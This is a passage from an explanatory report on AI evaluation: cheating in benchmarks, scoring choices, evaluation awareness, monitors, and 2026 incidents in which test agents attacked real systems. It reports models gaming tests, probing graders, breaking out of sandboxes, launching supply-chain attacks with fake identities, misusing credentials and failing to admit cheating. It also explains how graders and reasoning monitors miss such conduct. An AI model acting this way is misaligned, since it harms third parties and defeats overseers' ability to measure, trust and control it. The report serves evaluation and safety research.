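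That is roughly 50 times CAISI's figure. Several differences between the tests could explain this, including that Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them web-search tools. Dreadnode's neutral prompt also didn't forbid looking up solutions, so some models may have treated this as allowed. But CAISI's prompts for Cybench didn't forbid it either, so the missing rule can't explain the gap by itself.

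The 26.1% may also understate what the model can do without cheating, because Kouremetis counted any pass with signs of cheating as cheated, even when the model might have solved the task anyway.

### Attempts that don't raise the score

CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading, so the edits did not raise any scores.

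In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models' attempts to cheat in its cyber tests. The study counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal. Common examples were searching online for solutions, attacking a system that wasn't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran each of five models 475 times. Nobody told the models to cheat. The Decoder reports the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat.

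| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, the 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview. The difference between these two is therefore probably real, but the three OpenAI models could easily have the same rate. A second language model searched the records for attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

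AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training, including training in good behaviour, has a large effect. That is plausible, but AISI tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to rule out a link. Even if more capable models are no more inclined to cheat, they may succeed more often when they try.

An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and nobody catches it, so these attempts didn't necessarily inflate AISI's published scores. AISI checks the records of its published capability tests by hand, and as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully without being caught. If a model tries to cheat in 12% of runs and a quarter of those attempts work, cheating can add up to three percentage points to its score when nobody reviews the runs. If reviewers catch nine-tenths of the successful attempts,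 cheating adds at most 0.3 points.

### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators who detect cheating have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

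The model's estimated 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

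The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is too uncertain to be of much use. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

Each way of counting runs with cheating assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes the model would have failed all of those runs. This underestimates a model that could have done the work but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success assumes the model would always have succeeded, or that finding the shortcut demonstrates the same skill.

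Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that they were no harder or easier for the model than the runs that remain. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

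Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. On the logistic curve from the discussion of AISI's time horizon, with s = 0.6, those rates would correspond to horizons of about 3, 10 and 43 hours.

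The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far above the roughly 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The best choice of estimate depends on the claim. Someone who wants to give work to the model may reasonably count cheating as failure, because a cheated solution is useless to them. But for someone worried about what the model could do, the question is whether it could have succeeded without cheating, which none of the three estimates shows. METR could rerun the tasks with the loopholes closed, but this would be expensive, and the model might find new ones.

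METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. That seems sensible, although the other scores are useful evidence only if cheating didn't affect them too.

### How easily benchmarks can be beaten

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests benchmarks instead of models. It presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code for weaknesses and earn the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

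BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

- poor separation between the agent and the grader
- answers that the agent can reach
- graders that run code supplied by the agent
- AI judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer
- text matching that is too loose
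- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent can alter
- permissions that the agent doesn't need

The number of flaws is a poor guide to how much they matter, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Poor separation between agent and grader was one of the less common flaws, but by itself it often allowed an agent to beat a whole benchmark.

BenchJack's near-perfect scores show how much a determined cheat could gain, but not how often ordinary models cheat. BenchJack found SWE-bench Verified almost completely open to hacking, while CAISI found that only about 0.3% of runs on it had succeeded by cheating. CAISI's figure depends on whether models try to cheat, and the gap could narrow as they get better at finding loopholes. The gap is already smaller for IQuest-Coder-V1, which claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues,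 it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying repairs from the projects' own histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

To repair the benchmarks, a second agent patched the flaws that BenchJack had used, and the original attacks then almost always failed. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ways to hack the benchmarks. One round of repairs more than halved the share of hackable tasks on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

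For those four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the team repeated the cycle for up to three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had problems that require a redesign, not just a patch, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

A count of zero means only that BenchJack found no more flaws. The same coding agent, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the patching, so a different agent might notice flaws that it missed both times. These repairs also don't make the tasks fair, because SWE-bench Pro could become hard to hack and still reject correct work on the tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

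### When cheating is a form of skill

In security tests, cheating is especially hard to separate from skill. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that a security test measures the ability to find and exploit weaknesses, and that the test's own software has weaknesses too. They conclude that cheating and competence in this field draw on the same capability.

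The test environment therefore has to be more secure than the target. If a model has to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked encryption library inside an ordinary container (a sealed-off space on a computer), breaking out of the container may be easier than doing the task. A harder target makes this problem worse, because breaking out doesn't get any harder.

The argument is strong for this kind of cheating but weaker for others. Most of the cheating that CAISI found on Cybench consisted of looking up published solutions, which takes no hacking skill. Even when cheating requires the same skill as the test, a model that has the skill won't necessarily use it to cheat. Mythos Preview is better at hacking than GPT-5.4 but tried to cheat about half as often in AISI's study.

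A single action can count in tests of cyberattack skill, instruction following and reward hacking. Suppose an agent has to break into a server and recover a flag, but the rules put the computer that runs the test off limits. The agent breaks into that computer and finds the flag there.

| What the evaluator is testing | What the evaluator checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skill | Does the submitted flag match? | Success |
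| Instruction following | Did the agent stay within its limits? | Failure |
| Reward hacking | Did it earn the score by an unintended route? | A hack |

Each of the three verdicts is partly right. The break-in took skill, perhaps more than the intended task. It also broke a rule and spoiled the measurement of the skill the task was meant to test. If the prompt had set no limits, the break-in would still have been a reward hack, but not disobedience. If the agent had found the flag on a public website, it would have broken the rules without showing any hacking skill.

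A case from AISI's tests shows why checking only for the flag is not enough. AISI had set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. A model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. A grader that checked only for the flag would have recorded an ordinary failure, just as it would for a model that gave up.

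If out-of-scope break-ins count toward both a model's cyber score and its reward hacking rate, the two measures will tend to rise together even if skill and willingness to cheat are unrelated. Evaluators can avoid this by recording separately whether the model completed the intended task, whether it stayed within its limits and what skill it showed. ExploitGym does part of this by reporting flags that models captured through a flaw other than the intended one separately from official successes.

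### Reviewing what models did

The most direct way to catch cheating is to read the record of each run. This takes a long time, since the Dreadnode study had 1,518 runs averaging about 111 messages each. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a faster system, in which several language models read each record and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that it contains cheating. CAISI treats an average of 5 or more as a detection, and people then check the reported successes.

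CAISI found that the reviewers became more reliable when it gave them each task's intended solution, because a flag can be hidden in so many ways that honest work may look suspicious. Even so, reviewers can miss cheating that resembles normal work, as the Claude judges did on many of the impossible programming tasks described earlier.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. In AISI's study, models didn't reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help, because models often didn't discuss the cheating there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

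Reviewing outcomes can also reveal errors that involve no cheating. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a faulty testing program, sees it crash and reports a flaw in the target. A grader that checks only for a crash will accept the report, even though the flaw is in the agent's own program.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by isolating the grader on a separate computer, removing files that reveal solutions and restoring any tests that the model has changed. Measures like these eliminated most of the reward hacking in Thaman's experiment.

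Cutting off the internet is a harder choice, because people use it for legitimate work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that models mostly went online to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or use a public database of factored numbers in code-breaking tasks. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its cyber tests it lets models install software and visit approved sites. A model that can't read documentation might fail a task it could easily do in real life, so a test that restricts internet access to prevent cheating may underestimate the model's skill.

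No test environment is perfectly isolated, and models are getting better at breaking out. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest hiding random strings, called canaries, in places where an honest model has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in a run, the evaluator knows not to trust the score. They also propose paying for an attack on the test before using it. If an agent told to cheat can't do so for $10,000, and honest solutions cost less than that, a high score is more likely to have been earned honestly. This is some reassurance about models of similar skill, but a stronger model may find a cheaper way to cheat.

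### Writing clearer rules

Some cheating happens because the rules are missing or vague. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up flags for Cybench. Its rule for CVE-Bench was so broad that it seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, which human researchers would normally do. Such a rule puts models that obey it at a disadvantage. The new version allows models to download the code, forbids them to look up analyses of the vulnerability, and states that producing the effect by any other means will count as failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's AI reviewers.

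Prompts that forbid cheating reduce it but don't eliminate it. In the Dreadnode study, models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs with the neutral prompt and 8.5% with one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining attempts shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own systems. Four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one, though with only 23 tasks per model, some of these increases could be due to chance.

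A model can also have a low cheating rate because it doesn't try the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* leaves out one set of runs in which Grok 4.20, given the milder of two anti-cheating prompts, mostly stopped without trying them. Including those runs would have made the prompt look more effective than it was.

Evaluators also have to enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will still get higher scores. CAISI suggests removing runs that break the rules when violations are rare, and automatically marking those runs as failures when violations are common. A clear warning makes automatic failure fairer, but the score then measures both skill and obedience. A model that could have solved every task honestly but broke the rules in half its runs would score no more than 50%.

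## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2% of an evaluator's runs, and the graders judge every run correctly. The 2% still describes only those runs. Using it to predict how often the model will break rules for customers assumes that the test resembles the customers' work, that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that nothing important changes when the model works for longer or does millions of tasks instead of hundreds.

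A weighted average shows how much depends on the resemblance:

rate in use = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Each s is the share of real tasks of one kind, and each r is the rate of misbehaviour on tasks of that kind. Suppose a coding agent exceeds its authority in 0.05% of routine tasks but in 20% of tasks where a missing permission blocks it. If 1% of its real tasks are blocked, its rate in use is about 0.25%. A test with only blocked tasks would overestimate that rate by a factor of 80, and a test with only routine tasks would underestimate it by a factor of five.

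Test makers tend to choose blocked tasks, as they do in tests of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company picked the tasks in one deception test to provoke dishonesty, and warns that the rates won't match those in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use from such a test, an evaluator would need to know what share of that use each kind of task makes up, and these shares change as people give better models harder work.

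### Rare behaviour and long runs

If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour may still be about 1%. The chance of a clean record at a true rate p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p = 1%. So 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The two-sided Wilson interval used earlier gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3%. At a rate of 1%, a million runs would contain about 10,000 cases of misbehaviour.

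After n runs without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is roughly 3/n. To show that a million runs would contain no more than about ten events, an evaluator would need 300,000 runs without one. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range had a median cost of $168, and at that price 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. They weren't in one of AISI's tests, where later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. Even 300 independent runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks.

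Longer runs give a model more chances to go wrong. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its authority in each hour of work, the chance is about 3% over 30 hours. The risk could rise faster than this, because an agent that has failed for hours may be more likely to try something it shouldn't. In 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during test runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

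The rate of these incidents, which comprised seven runs, depends heavily on which transcripts the evaluator counts. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work and found no other cases as serious, which makes the rate about one run per 69 million transcripts. Its first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three of the incidents, comprising six runs, or about one run per 23,500 transcripts. Neither figure is the rate for Anthropic's customers, who mostly don't ask Claude to attack anything and whose version has safeguards that these runs lacked.

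### Opposite results for the same two models

In September 2026, OpenAI and AISI both compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked them in opposite orders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. AISI found that Astra carried out unrequested attacks much more often than Sol.

OpenAI's largest comparison replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had each model produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated the responses of any tools it used. A monitor, also a language model, then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

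Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. The counts are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's true rate is about 31% to 70% of Sol's. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

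AISI instead simulated a difficult hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker adds malicious code to software that other people install. Language models simulated everything the agents could reach, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which are in the last row of the table. The older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack.

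| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at severity 3 or above in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or denied access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted, off-limits target during a hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

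The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and a forbidden way to get ahead. OpenAI created the planted target by hiding a second flag in the software around some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. Reaching it took about as much skill as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. Sol often attacked that software and Astra never did, yet Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol in AISI's test. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that a model playing text games could avoid one kind of hack and still use another.

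### What could reconcile the results

Both rankings may be correct for the situations they cover. In a mix of tasks like OpenAI's replayed ones and tasks like AISI's, Astra would misbehave more often than Sol only if AISI's kind made up more than about 0.3% of the total. For most users, the share is probably far lower. But this calculation treats a supply-chain attack and reading somebody's Slack messages as equally bad. If one attack counted as much as 100 flags, the break-even share would fall to about 0.003%.

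The wording of the rules also had a large effect. OpenAI's system card includes earlier counts from AISI, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later that month, so AISI had probably changed the test or what it counted as an attack. A rate that can vary this much within one project is a weak basis for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

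Astra also asked for permission for certain actions in 81% of runs in the earlier test, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so Astra's rate might be much lower in a workplace where somebody answers such requests. However, many companies use agents so that staff don't have to answer them.

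Skill may explain part of the gap. AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks, so it leaves out failed attempts, and the three models' rates rise with their capability. But skill can't explain Astra's behaviour on OpenAI's planted target, which it was skilled enough to attack.

OpenAI's replay may make Astra look better behaved than it is. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written chain of thought, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra reveals less there than Sol does. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also replayed only the final turn of a task that another model had started, so the results leave out any trouble Astra would have caused earlier.

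OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less than Sol in everyday coding at OpenAI. That claim is much narrower than "better aligned", and AISI's result is a good reason not to extend it to difficult hacking tasks with loose rules.

### How evaluators detect evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They usually detect it by having a second model search the chain of thought for remarks that the task is probably a test. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. They also appeared in 0.76% of the original records of real work, so either models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one or the search produces false alarms.

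Models express awareness of being tested much more often in tests that resemble real work less closely. Apollo Research, an organization that checks models for deception, tested Astra in six scenarios before its release. At the extra-high reasoning setting, Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Searching the chain of thought misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can instead look for signs of it in the network's internal activity, though such methods are less established. Failure First's summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists a rate of about 29% for awareness that the model did not express.

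Evaluators can also measure how realistic a test is. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of records, one real and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol mistook the replay for the real record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The replay seems to have been quite realistic, but a model looking for clues could have found some.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

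Awareness of being tested could raise or lower a measured rate. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check, or it may do things it would avoid elsewhere because it thinks nothing is real and nobody can be hurt. AISI considers the second possibility the main limitation of its Astra result. The test environment was simulated, and Astra often considered whether it was.

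The simplest check is to leave out the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this for its replay, severe flags fell by about 57% from Sol to Astra, instead of 53%. Stated awareness of a test therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but the check can't remove runs in which a model was aware of a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one scenario, a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompts explained the harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The 3/n rule puts an upper limit of about 0.015% on its rate, but only for runs in which the model is equally likely to suspect a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way,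 because Astra expressed awareness of being tested so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

A better experiment changes only the evidence about whether the model's surroundings are real. Anthropic did this with the record of one of its incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic restarted it from points in the record and edited the evidence there to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

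The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a similar experiment that AISI did with its own incident. Researchers edited a summary of the model's work so far to say that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked whether an attack would be harmful, Mythos 5 often agreed that it would, then went ahead. It also wrongly called real targets simulated but never made the opposite mistake, which AISI calls motivated reasoning.

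These experiments are evidence against the excuse that the model attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. Anthropic had given roughly that excuse in July, based on the model's written reasoning, and withdrew it after the replays. The experiments also show that it is risky to infer a model's beliefs from what it writes.

Other models respond more to what they are told. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and had correctly recognized that the company was real. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so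 the test doesn't show whether they would have stopped in a real network.

### Break-ins during tests in July 2026

Several evaluations in 2026 led to real incidents, which give some evidence of how well tests predict how models behave outside them. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal cyber evaluation built around difficult ExploitGym problems. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

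AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-range test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

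Seven models took part in the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference, but it assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and other agents used what it had left behind. The 10 runs in 122 are therefore better read as a handful of events than as a stable rate of 8%.

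The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets in this set-up. It does seem unsurprising that some attacks happened, but the set-up doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all of them, or why that model attacked in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

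### Had earlier scores pointed to these incidents?

By the summer of 2026, the best models could complete long attacks on simulated networks in capability tests, so nobody should have been surprised that such models could attack a real network.

Scores for behaviour had given a weaker warning. A week before AISI detected its incident, it had published its study of cheating, in which models sometimes attacked systems outside the task. The study suggested that models might do this, but not how severe it could be. AISI writes that it did not expect the behaviour to go this far, and had thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training not to deceive people. The study also gave little indication of which model would be worst, since it covered Mythos Preview but not Mythos 5.

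Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The tests had found milder cases. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs, and Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical in a business simulation, then reasoned its way into doing it. But Anthropic had never given its models a cyber exercise that could not be solved within its scope and that contained signs of both simulation and reality.

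Limited time also restricted the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring the model's use. A day of testing can include thousands of short tasks, but it is too short to include a 34-hour run.

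Both companies later built tests that reproduce the behaviour. Sol's 55.4% on the planted target suggests that OpenAI would have noticed the problem if it had run such a test earlier. But OpenAI designed the test with the Hugging Face break-in in mind, and building a test for a known failure is much easier than predicting the next one.

### The case for propensity tests

A test that can't predict how often a model will misbehave in real use can still show which conditions make misbehaviour more likely. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (April 2026) aimed to find out when and why models act against their users' intentions. The method is to change one feature of a situation, such as the wording of the rules, and run the model again. The fall in Astra's attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 is a result of this kind. Anyone who runs an agent can act on it by stating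 the limits explicitly, without knowing how often the agent would otherwise attack.

Replaying a real incident can isolate the model's contribution in the same way. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted four models from the same point in the record of AISI's incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and the other three in 0% to 13%. This difference shows that the model mattered as well as AISI's set-up. However, the 83% doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack in a new test, because the replays started close to the attack. A single run can also give a misleading picture of how a model usually behaves. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but in most replays it continued.

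Replays of ordinary tasks come closest to measuring how often a behaviour occurs in real use, because they keep the mix of tasks that people actually set. They can also reveal problems that an overall rate would hide. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall but more often for searching for credentials, which gives OpenAI a specific problem to work on. However, the tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, and the company doesn't treat the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. Replays also use past tasks, and people may give a more capable model different ones.

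### The case against

The strongest reason for doubt is that test makers can only include situations they have thought of. AISI says its test of supply-chain attacks shows the value of learning from past incidents, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is also an open problem.

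Simple features of a test's design can also lead to very different results, according to evidence on tests of AI systems' values cited in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on situations like those in a test, and a low rate then shows only that the training worked in those situations. OpenAI reduced this risk by building two of its tests, the one with warnings and a similar one with blocked commands, after Astra's training had finished. The two-sided model described earlier might reduce the dependence on any single design, because it estimates a tendency from many situations instead of reporting one rate, but it can only use situations that someone has written.

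AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as still nascent, and the record of 2026 supports that. They are useful for comparing models under stated conditions and identifying conditions to avoid. A low rate of misbehaviour is a poor reason to give a model unsupervised access to real systems, particularly if the test was short or the model suspected it was being tested.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should therefore depend less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring what they do. Monitoring covers real situations, but monitors can be wrong in the same way as graders. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of its three main incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's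 live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

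## Properties that are harder to turn into a test

When a run ends, an evaluator can check whether the model captured a flag, wrote the required number of words or opened a solution file. Many properties that people care about can't be checked so directly. A company may want to know whether a model has good research judgement, whether it can trust the model with customers' data, or whether the model will make its staff more productive.

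A property can be hard to turn into a test for four reasons. People may disagree about what it means. There may be no quick way to check whether an attempt succeeded. The effects may take months to appear. And the evaluator may need to know what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe. Medical researchers face this last problem too, since a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway. They therefore compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't.

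| Property | Meaning | Way to check | Result known | Needs a comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skill | Mostly agreed | Captured flag | End of the run | No |
| Following format instructions | Agreed | Short program | At once | No |
| Reward hacking | Disputed in borderline cases | Search for known shortcuts | End of the run | No |
| Research judgement | Disputed | Expert review | Weeks to years | No |
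| Trustworthiness | Disputed | None that covers every situation | Perhaps never | No |
| Effect on the world | Depends on the effect | Measured outcomes | Months to years | Yes |

The properties in the top half of the table are easier to test partly because test makers narrowed them. IFEval leaves out instructions about tone, and most cyber ranges have no defenders. It is as hard to measure how much a model would help a human attacker as it is to measure any property in the bottom half.

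### Research judgement

Research judgement includes choosing a question worth asking, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognizing when an approach has failed. Existing benchmarks mostly cover other parts of research. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating this benchmark fifteen months later. But the model starts with someone else's question and experimental design, so it needs little judgement of its own.

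Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences where reviewers don't know who wrote them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this a weak test. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

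Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for tokens, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

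The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents soon dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused.

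The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and their built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The AI reviews had listed many of the faults that the human experts found, but the serious ones were lost among minor complaints. Research judgement would be much easier to test if AI reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad ones. Two bad papers can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

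Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents would fail, since the 95% Wilson interval for the acceptance rate runs from 0% to 66%. The detailed reviews are better evidence than the count because they show where the reasoning went wrong. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

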